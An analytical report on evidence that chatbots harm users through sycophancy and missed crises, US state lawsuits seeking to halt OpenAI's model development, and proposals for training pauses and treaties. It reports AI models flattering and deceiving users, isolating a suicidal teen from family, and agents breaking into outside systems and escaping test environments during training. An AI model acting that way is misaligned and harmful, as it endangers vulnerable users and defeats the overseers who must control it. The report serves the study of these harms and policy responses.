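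### OpenAI's estimates and the missing base rate

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis while using it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
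| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once. The estimates are fragile, as OpenAI warned, because the signs are so rare. A detection program that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would flag about 800,000 people, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The closest later figure from another company is Anthropic's, for December 2025, but it counts conversations with Claude that could distort someone's sense of reality, not users who seem ill.

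Even if the estimates are exactly right, they don't show whether ChatGPT caused the crises, because hundreds of millions of people will include many in crisis whatever software they use. The relevant comparison is between the share among ChatGPT users and the share among similar people who don't use it, and OpenAI gave no such base rate.

A figure the size of OpenAI's 0.15% would be unsurprising even if ChatGPT did no harm. In the US government's 2022 survey of drug use and health, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had been planning for about five weeks, then about 0.14% of adults would have been doing so in a typical week (1.5% × 5/52). The five weeks are a guess, and many people never tell a chatbot what they are planning, so the close match does not show that ChatGPT is harmless.

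A higher rate than in the general population would not prove harm either, because people in distress may seek out ChatGPT, which is free and available at all hours. ChatGPT could also be harming its users without pushing their rate above the general population's, if they were otherwise healthier than average.

The estimates are more useful for judging the stakes. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and ChatGPT answers 1% of them badly, 12,000 people a week get a bad answer, whatever caused their crisis.

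### The clinical evidence on "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is a journalists' term, not a diagnosis. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Most of the evidence since then is individual cases.

Many of these cases come from the press. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed more than a dozen reported cases in 2025. Typically the person believed that they had a spiritual mission, that the AI was conscious or godlike, or that they and the chatbot were in love. The reports described delusions, but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany them in schizophrenia. However, journalists hear about the most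 striking cases and seldom see medical records, so the patients may have had symptoms that the reports left out.

In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a case for which they had both the patient's records and her chat logs. A 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Her delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily.

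In the first large study of medical records, Østergaard and his colleagues (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose chatbot use had possibly harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is 0.07% of the patients, and probably an undercount, since clinicians rarely asked about chatbots at the time. The study could not show that the chatbots caused the deterioration. It also covered only people already in psychiatric care, so it can't measure how often chatbots harm people who were previously well.

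Some psychiatrists doubt that "AI psychosis" is a distinct condition. James MacCabe, a specialist in psychosis at King's College London, has called the term a misnomer because the reported cases involve delusions and not the full range of psychotic symptoms. Another reason for doubt is that patients have long built delusions out of the technology of their day, including radio, television and the internet, and radio is not considered a cause of schizophrenia. On this view, the chatbot supplies the content of a delusion that the person would have developed anyway.

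The comparison with radio is only partly convincing. A patient who believes that a newsreader is sending him messages gets no reply when he asks if it's true, but a chatbot can reply, agree and add details. Chandra and colleagues' simulation shows how such agreement could strengthen a false belief, although it involved no patients. A chatbot could also make an ordinary illness start sooner, last longer or go untreated, which on present evidence seems more likely than its causing a new disorder.

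### What would show causation

A court has to consider both whether chatbots can cause psychosis or suicide at all and whether one did so in a particular case. Evidence that answers one question may not help answer the other.

Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom check whether it stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. The case of the woman in Pierre and colleagues' report nearly fits this pattern. But her medication and stimulants changed as well, so the chatbot's effect can't be separated from theirs. A series of patients for whom only chatbot use changed would be much stronger evidence.

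To find out whether heavy chatbot users develop psychosis more often than other people, researchers would need to follow a very large number of people, starting before any of them became ill. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues put new cases at about 27 a year per 100,000 people. If heavy use doubled that risk, researchers would expect about five cases a year among 10,000 heavy users instead of about three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 500,000, they would expect 270 instead of 135, which chance would be very unlikely to produce. OpenAI has the chats of enough users for such a study, but national health services hold the medical records. Linking the two, with patients' consent, would be the most useful thing either could do to answer the question.

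Even that study would have trouble separating harm caused by chatbots from heavy use by people who were already becoming ill. Sudden changes of model could help, because users do not choose when they happen. For instance, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, researchers could have checked whether crises declined more among its heaviest users than among users of other chatbots. The result would be hard to interpret if losing a favourite model itself caused distress. Randomized trials of the worst outcomes would be unethical, because researchers would have to assign people to a chatbot expecting some of them to become psychotic.

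Statistics on heavy use and psychosis could not settle an individual case. If heavy use doubled the risk, about half of the heavy users who became psychotic would have done so anyway, and the statistics could not identify which ones. Full transcripts would help, because they could show whether a delusion appeared first in the user's messages or in the chatbot's, and whether a plan to tell a parent came before or after a reply that discouraged it. Experts could also test whether other models answered more safely when given the same conversation. Safer answers could show that a better design was available, but they could not show that the person would have lived if the chatbot had used it.

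### Manipulation, missed crisis or weakened safeguards

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post titled "Helping people when they need it most". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the post as a list of safeguards the company hoped to improve. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

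That account fits much of what the Raines allege. It explains how ChatGPT could refer Adam to help 100 times and still answer questions it should have refused, and how both sides could therefore be quoting the same transcripts accurately. The experiments also give it some support. In Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy test, nearly all the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. The account fits the Habib case less well, because his father counted dozens of the troubling phrases in just three sessions.

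If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages by the time he sent his last photograph, but nobody had arranged for anything to happen when it did. That was a larger failure than missing signs of a crisis, and a better detector would not have fixed it. Detection can still be hard. The photograph allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, and Fortune (2025) describes a study in which three chatbots regularly refused the riskiest of 30 questions about suicide but responded inconsistently to slightly less direct ones.

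Neither explanation accounts for the replies about Adam's family. A weakened safeguard might let a model answer a forbidden question, but it doesn't explain why the model would present itself as a truer friend than his brother. If ChatGPT wrote those messages as quoted, they are manipulative in the sense used here, because they used a boy's loneliness to keep him from people who might have helped. But they may not amount to a pattern, since the lawyers chose a few passages from thousands of chats, and Adam apparently told ChatGPT that he had kept reaching out to people. A model that continues an intimate conversation in the same tone could occasionally produce such lines even if its training never rewarded isolating users.

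The case against OpenAI over Adam's death is strongest where it concerns safeguards that failed in long conversations and warnings that led to no action. It is fair to call some of the alleged replies manipulative, but not yet the system as a whole. In the delusion suits, the lawyers may be using "manipulation" to mean sycophancy. The chatbot agrees with other users too, but a man in a manic episode is the least able to discount its agreement.

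## State lawsuits that ask courts to halt OpenAI's development

A state attorney general can sue OpenAI under a consumer protection law without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. The state mainly has to show that the company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, and it can ask for orders that protect everyone in the state. Families who sue have to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in what happened to one person. At least ten states sued OpenAI in 2026: Florida in June, eight more in October and California in November. Florida also asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards.

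### Florida's complaint

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it.

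Florida describes ChatGPT's sycophancy as a feature meant to "manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", because long conversations supply training data and sell subscriptions. The state makes the same argument about ChatGPT's imitation of emotion. It alleges that people, especially children, confide in ChatGPT because it calls itself "I" and presents itself as a friend.

The main example is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school and came to believe he had found a mathematical theory that broke modern encryption. ChatGPT allegedly told him he would need the paid version to work the theory out, and he upgraded at once. When he asked whether it was only role-playing, it said it was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

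If the logs are quoted accurately, the answer about role-playing was manipulative in the sense used here, because it deceived Brooks on the one point he was trying to check. It is harder to show that OpenAI planned this. The advice to upgrade could reflect a sales strategy, or the model could have generated a plausible next step. Florida also cites a Washington Post review of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But "yes" is the right answer to many questions, so the ratio alone is weak evidence of sycophancy. Like the Raines, Florida ties OpenAI's admission about the April 2025 update to Adam Raine, who died before the update came out.

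OpenAI chose the update that brought users back most often. That is better evidence of a commercial motive, though it looks more like carelessness than a plan to exploit anyone. Florida may not need to prove a plan, because under its consumer protection law a violation is "willful" if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

Each willful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A judge could count violations differently or award far less, but the possible penalty gives the state leverage that a single family lacks.

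Florida's complaint asks for damages, penalties and permanent orders to end the practices it describes "in the State of Florida". It does not explicitly ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models. The closest it comes is listing, among those practices, designing and offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". An order against that practice would require OpenAI to test its models properly but would let the company keep building them.

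Also in June, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI over possible harm to users. The company promised to respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026). A subpoena only makes a company hand over records, but these records might contain important evidence, such as how much weight OpenAI gave to users' ratings in training.

### The request for a temporary injunction

OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court. Mealey's' *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that in July the state called the company's arguments for the move "frivolous" and accused it of trying to delay the litigation. The case returned to Highlands County circuit court in September, and on September 28 Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues.

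Florida's central request is to stop OpenAI from developing its product without "third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The order would bind both OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The other main request is to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.

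The order Florida requested would be a conditional training halt, because development could resume once an outside party approved the safeguards. Adults could keep using the current ChatGPT. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) is a fair headline as long as readers don't take it to mean a permanent stop. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) is more exact, describing a temporary stop until more safety measures are in place.

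To order "third-party approved" safeguards, a judge would have to decide who approves them, what standard they must meet, and what counts as a new model. The last question matters for sycophancy because an order limited to new models might not have covered the April 2025 update, which changed the behaviour of a model already in use.

Florida argued that OpenAI had practically consented to the injunction against it. In its motion, quoted in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state calls this a rare case in which the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction. Uthmeier added in a video that if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down, he could join the request. The argument is rhetorically effective, but wanting the whole industry to slow down does not mean agreeing to stop alone.

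No ruling on the motion or written opposition from OpenAI appears to have been reported by early December 2026. OpenAI may respond as it did to the October suits, when it said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

### Which facts support which order

Press accounts of the motion suggest that Florida cites the agents that broke into other systems to argue for the halt, and the harm to users to argue for limits on the product. Florida's filings mostly confirm this.

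| Order Florida wants | Main facts offered for it | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| No new models without independent safeguards | Break-ins by AI agents, warnings of human extinction | Well for testing agents, poorly for harm to users |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Adam Raine's death, studies of teenagers, weak age checks | Well for restrictions, less well for a full ban |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent | Data collection that starts before anyone gives an age | Closely |
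| No misleading claims about safety or accuracy | Advertisements, set against errors and dangerous advice | Closely |
| No prolonging of conversations, and less humanlike language | Sycophancy, suggestions to keep talking, Brooks's delusion | Well for prolonging, weakly for the word "I" |

In asking for the halt, Florida cites the break-in at Hugging Face in July, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, notes that some of this happened without OpenAI's knowledge. These incidents bear directly on development because a model can do this kind of damage during testing, before the company has sold it to anyone, whereas a model that flatters people can harm users only once people are using it.

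Contrary to the press account, Florida was already citing the risk of extinction in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. It argued that ChatGPT's dangers outweighed its benefits, partly because OpenAI's own leaders had warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The break-ins gave Florida recent incidents to cite in support of that argument.

Florida also connects harm to users with how OpenAI develops models. It alleges that Altman pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review, and that Raine, Brooks and three other people in its examples were using that model. If this is true, it is a good reason to require independent testing before release, but a weaker reason to stop training, since OpenAI could withhold a trained model until it passed.

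Florida's design defect claim weakens the case for halting OpenAI's development. To show that a safer design was feasible, Florida argues that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot". If so, the company could fix the features that hurt users without giving up new models.

The evidence on minors is substantial but uneven. In one study that Florida cites, chatbots including ChatGPT expressed support 90% of the time for a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. In another, 23% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. Much of this research covers chatbots in general, and some of the most disturbing replies are typical of companion apps. Florida also cites the MIT and OpenAI trial for its link between heavy use and loneliness, but that link was only a correlation, and the participants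 were adults.

A full ban would also stop a 17-year-old from getting help with geometry. The evidence more directly supports real age checks and tighter limits on emotional conversations. OpenAI says it has moved in that direction since June, with ChatGPT for Teens introduced in August. If those protections work, they weaken the case for a ban, though a judge would want evidence beyond the company's own claims.

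Florida's request about the word "I" is the weakest. The state treats first-person language as a false claim to be human, but under its own legal standard, the test is whether a practice would mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Most adults know they are talking to a chatbot, and a narrower order could cover young children, who may not know.

### The eight suits of 14 October

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share outside lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The eight suits are therefore not independent findings about ChatGPT.

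The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They argue that it built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. The alleged abuses include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called the chatbot a "fake friend" to children.

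According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states offer sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, much as states had argued against social media companies. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a social media company chooses to add endless scrolling, while a chatbot can learn to flatter from training that wasn't meant to produce flattery, as the experiments on simulated users showed. A state could answer that OpenAI knew about the problem after April 2025, and that a company is responsible for such a feature if it knowingly keeps it. That argument is strongest for OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025.

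The states also allege that OpenAI's agents committed computer crimes or acted against their users' intentions. Bernard and Hendrix single out only Iowa as bringing a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. A judge who upheld that count could limit how OpenAI tests agents, or only impose a penalty, without ruling on flattery.

Iowa's two complaints against OpenAI have different origins. The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* shows that by mid-May the state was seeking outside lawyers for a possible suit over OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT. The complaint about AI agents came later. In August, Bird led 15 states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The October suits combined the consumer case with the security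 scare, and the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) mentions both.

Bird also used Altman's words against him, quoting his remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). The remark is uncomfortable for OpenAI, but it is not an admission that any particular safety claim was false.

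### California's suit

California sued on 16 November, almost entirely over how OpenAI develops its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when experimenting with and training its models, and that it tested dangerous models in environments they could escape. OpenAI allegedly admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California also alleges that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

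Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of both danger and deception. The deception California alleges concerns how securely OpenAI tests its models, and the case does not rest on companion harms.

California also warns that OpenAI is racing towards AI that builds the next generation of AI, and argues that developers need safeguards during training and testing as well as after release. The state wants an injunction and an order to remove the danger. This might mean secure test environments and better monitoring, with development continuing under those safeguards. If a state court does restrain OpenAI's development, this case looks like a more natural basis for it than claims about what ChatGPT told lonely users.

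### Whether a court could order a halt

Florida's first difficulty is that its September motion goes beyond its June complaint. A temporary injunction normally protects claims the plaintiff has already made, but Florida filed its complaint before the break-in at Hugging Face and didn't ask for a halt in it. The state can amend the complaint to add the agents. Until it does, OpenAI can argue that Florida is seeking a broader order before trial than the complaint requests.

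Another problem is that Florida law may not cover OpenAI's conduct in other states, even though a Florida judge with authority over the company can order it to do things there. The state's consumer protection law applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. Training a model in another state, before anyone can use it, is not obviously any of these. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on that definition, but it requires harm to the public in Florida, and the best-known break-ins affected organisations elsewhere.

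The US Constitution also limits how far one state may control business in another. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers raised most of them in other states. By analogy, Florida would have a stronger case for barring OpenAI from offering a model to Floridians until an independent party had checked it, because such an order would limit releases but not training. California has less of this problem because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

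Florida must also show that it is likely to win, that an injunction serves the public interest and, ordinarily, that people will suffer harm that money can't repair. A child's death is irreparable, but the order has to prevent the harm, and halting work on the next model wouldn't stop teenagers from talking to the current one. For ChatGPT's users, the limits on the product meet this requirement much more easily than the halt does. The case for the halt is stronger when it rests on the danger from the agents, if Florida can show that another escape is likely and could hurt people in the state.

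Florida's delay may also count against it, since it asked for emergency relief almost four months after suing. The state can reply that the case spent part of that time in federal court and that the break-ins were new. Some courts also presume irreparable harm when a law authorises the government to seek an injunction, which could help Florida with its consumer protection claims.

The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to some of the orders but barely affects others. It doesn't protect false advertising, so Florida can probably stop safety claims that it proves are misleading. An order about which pronouns a chatbot may use looks much more like control of speech, and judges are especially reluctant to restrict speech before a trial. Banning minors from using the chatbot would also limit what they may read, including much that is harmless. An order to halt development is harder to classify,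 because training a model is conduct but the model's output is mostly words.

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. Judge Conway declined at an early stage to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a private suit over the shooting at Florida State University, and a victim's widow is contesting it in federal court, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

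OpenAI could also argue that federal law overrides the states. Florida tried to guard against this by stating that it brings no federal claims, although one count borrows its standard from the federal law on children's online privacy. The wider argument is weak while there is no general federal law on how companies develop AI, but it could become strong if Congress passed one that displaced state rules. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. Even a moratorium might not block these suits, because they rely mainly on general rules about deception, negligence and nuisance.

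Any order would bind only OpenAI and those acting with it. According to Stan, Florida's motion cites a report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic is not a defendant and could keep training its models. Several judges could also issue different orders against OpenAI. Because a company usually trains one model for the whole country, the strictest order would in practice apply everywhere, including in states whose judges had refused to grant it.

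A settlement could avoid many of these problems, since OpenAI can agree to terms that a court might lack the power to impose. OpenAI faces considerable pressure to settle. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counted about 80 injury and state suits against the company in mid-October, and put Meta's August settlement over social media addiction at $16.7 billion. In a settlement, the states could ask OpenAI to let outsiders test its models for sycophancy before release, or to disclose how it uses people's ratings in training.

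## Whether a training halt fits these harms

A Florida judge may lack the power to halt OpenAI's development, but a legislature or an international treaty could require one. Whether a halt would protect anyone from a flattering or manipulative chatbot depends mainly on what caused the harm.

| Case | Who was harmed | Evidence that training caused it | Did greater capability make it worse? | What ended or reduced it |
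|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users in general, with little record of individual damage | Fairly strong: OpenAI's own diagnosis | No sign of it | Return to an earlier, milder version |
| Adam Raine's death | A boy of 16, allegedly | Indirect; failed safeguards explain more | Unknown | Nothing in time |
| Delusions among ChatGPT users | Dozens of people in press reports and lawsuits | Plausible, but illness is often a rival explanation | Unknown | Hospital treatment, in some cases |
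| Sewell Setzer's death | A boy of 14, allegedly | None made public | Unknown | Nothing in time; Character.AI later restricted minors |
| Companion apps that resist goodbyes | Users trying to leave | Weak; imitation of role-play fits as well | No sign of it | One app avoided it, probably by design |

Training is the leading explanation in only one of these cases, and none of them ended because a company stopped training models. The capability column is nearly empty because nobody has compared how weaker and stronger models affect the same vulnerable people, so "No sign of it" is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter.

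### What the main proposals would halt

The best-known proposals for a halt mostly addressed other dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 27,000 people had signed by early May 2023, asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It warned of machines filling information channels with "propaganda and untruth", which is closer to mass persuasion than to manipulation in a private conversation. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have covered systems already on the market, so Replika, which had upset its users a month before the letter, could have continued unchanged.

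The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive. The last covers only misleading designers or regulators about the other four, so a chatbot that falsely told a lonely man it missed him would not violate it. A later declaration, from an IDAIS meeting in London, focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

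Manipulation appears most clearly in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It names "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children" among the dangers and asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples of red lines without endorsing any. One would forbid deploying systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. Chatbots have already out-argued elite debaters in text, so the first condition may be met, and whether the ban applied would then depend on the second. Another would forbid systems that facilitate hidden or manipulative interactions with minors.

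Both examples restrict how companies deploy or use AI. The organisers' examples of limits on development concern other dangers, such as systems that replicate themselves or that nobody can shut down. The experts at a December 2025 meeting drew a similar distinction. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), they discussed barring a system from release if it could shift beliefs or create romantic attachments on a scale that threatened the autonomy of "a large proportion of users". They raised the possibility of halting development when discussing loss of control over AI. The release rule would not block a companion chatbot that ruined one user in a thousand, since that is not a large proportion.

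The superintelligence statement of October 2025 has the simplest trigger. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists the concerns behind the statement, which range from lost jobs to human extinction. They include loss of dignity and control but not manipulation by chatbots.

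The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has turned that idea into a draft treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need none. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so an early enough ban would have ruled out most of the leading chatbots.

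Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the treaty, say they are motivated mainly by the fear that misaligned AI will take over. They add that a halt would reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI. They cite OpenAI's explanation of its sycophantic update, and they argue that misbehaviour by current models shows how little control developers have over what training produces. They seem to care about sycophancy more as a symptom of this larger problem than as a harm to users.

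### Why a limit on computing power misses flattery

A short calculation shows how little of the training behind sycophancy such a treaty would reach. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a fragment of text). Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the Llama model in Williams and colleagues' experiment, on 10 million tokens of rated conversation:

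6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about 1/20,000 of the level that would attract inspectors' attention. A commercial chatbot is larger, but a company could still train an existing model of 200 billion parameters on about 8 million rated conversations of 1,000 tokens each before it reached 10²² FLOP, ignoring the compute needed to generate the replies. The company could therefore make a popular chatbot more flattering without asking permission.

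Two other provisions of the draft treaty fit sycophancy better than its limits on computing power. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and the treaty's technical body could leave user-feedback training off that list. The same body could pause a run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase broad enough to include manipulation. But officials would be looking for signs of superintelligence, so a sycophantic chatbot is unlikely to worry them.

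### An argument from companion harms to a halt

None of these proposals argues from companion harms to a halt on training. Someone who wanted to make that argument would need roughly these premises:

1. The harm is severe enough to justify stopping.
2. It comes from abilities that models gain in training.
3. It grows as models become larger or more capable.
4. A test can detect it in time.
5. Stopping training would prevent it, and lesser measures would not.
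6. Countries have to act together, because otherwise the harm would continue elsewhere.

The first premise is stronger than it looks. In their paper on the lessons of social media, Li and colleagues argue that people underestimate harms that build up over many uses because no single event draws attention to them. They call this "trajectory neglect" and argue that a harm isn't small just because it is hard to see. Their argument responds to the common objection that these harms, unlike a pandemic or a war, fall on individuals and build up slowly. They do not claim that such harms are as bad as an existential catastrophe.

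Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot with 800 million users caused one user in 10 million to die by suicide each year, or 80 people. More than 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, so national statistics wouldn't reveal those 80, but regulators would act against a toy or a medicine that killed as many. Severe harm can therefore justify strong measures even without a catastrophe, but its severity doesn't show which measure to choose. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would give up beneficial AI and impose costs on industry, and they think the risk of extinction outweighs both. Eighty deaths would be a much weaker reason to give up better medical AI, for example, particularly if a less burdensome measure could prevent them.

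### Whether larger models do more harm

The second premise is only partly right. Training can make a chatbot more sycophantic, as the GPT-4o update probably showed, but it does so by changing the model's propensity to agree with people, and agreeing takes little ability. Chai's engineers made their chatbot more engaging using GPT-J, an open model with just 6 billion parameters, and Claude 1.3, primitive by today's standards, was already apologising for mistakes it hadn't made.

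Later models have not become steadily more sycophantic either. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and flattered people less, and neither of the two comparisons across model releases found a clear trend. If scale alone made flattery worse, the rise should have shown up by now, unless developers' countermeasures hid it.

Supporters of a halt can reply that flattery is the wrong thing to measure, because a stronger model may be better at working out what a person fears and choosing when to influence them. There is some evidence for this. In Eshuijs and colleagues' simulations, larger models exploited susceptible users more in two of the three settings, and models' political persuasiveness also rises somewhat with computing power. But the larger models did less harm in the therapy conversations, the setting closest to the cases in court.

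So the third premise looks false for ordinary flattery and remains open for targeted manipulation. Researchers could test it by giving small and large models the same training on approval, then having each talk for several weeks to volunteers who know the purpose of the study. If the larger models singled out susceptible people more accurately, the case for limiting scale would be much stronger.

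### The trouble with a test that triggers a halt

A conditional training halt needs a trigger. MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but its draft acknowledges that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so it relies on computing power instead. Computing power may be a tolerable proxy for the approach of superintelligence, but it is a poor one for sycophancy, which small models also show. A halt aimed at companion harms would therefore need a test of behaviour.

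Such a test would need a very large number of participants to detect rare harms. If a chatbot made one user in 1,000 severely dependent, a trial with 1,000 volunteers would have a 37% chance of including no such person (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). About 3,000 volunteers would give a 95% chance of at least one case, but one case would not show that the chatbot was responsible. To tell a rate of two in 1,000 from an ordinary rate of one in 1,000, a conventional trial would need about 23,500 people in each group. A total of 981 people completed the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT.

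The experts at the December 2025 meeting faced a similar problem. The Future Society reports that they found it hard to agree on what counts as "material" manipulation or how to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological injury. Several warned that regulators may never act if they wait for the numbers that industry asks for. The experts suggested comparing people working alone, people helped by AI, and AI working alone. That design suits questions such as how well a system can deceive somebody, but it is less useful for dependence, which has no obvious equivalent in a person working alone.

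It is also hard to see what a halt on training adds to a rule about release. If a test can reliably detect that a model manipulates people, the company can keep the model from the public until it passes. A flattering model does little harm before release, unlike an agent that breaks into computers. If no test can detect the manipulation, nothing would trigger a conditional halt.

Learned targeting is the strongest argument against this conclusion. Standard tests missed it in Williams and colleagues' simulations, so neither a release rule nor a training halt that relied on those tests would have caught it. Learned targeting is therefore a reason to restrict the training practice itself, without waiting for a model to fail a test.

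### Whether stopping would have helped

Once OpenAI decided to withdraw the April 2025 update, it did so in about a day, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a halt on training would work. But the withdrawal was incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version that was also sycophantic, and in August it restored GPT-4o after customers complained. A supporter of a halt could fairly argue that withdrawal was available as a lesser measure and that commercial pressure weakened it twice.

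A halt on all training would have been worse in one respect, because OpenAI later reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy through further training. If it had stopped training in April 2025, users would have kept GPT-4o. A rule that stopped new models without allowing repairs to old ones could leave a harmful chatbot in place for years. Most supporters of a halt have allowed for this. Under the 2023 letter's proposal, labs would have spent the pause making existing systems more accurate, trustworthy and loyal, and MIRI's draft permits small training runs and allows exceptions. With those exceptions, however, the benefit to users comes from the repairs, which don't require a halt on anything else.

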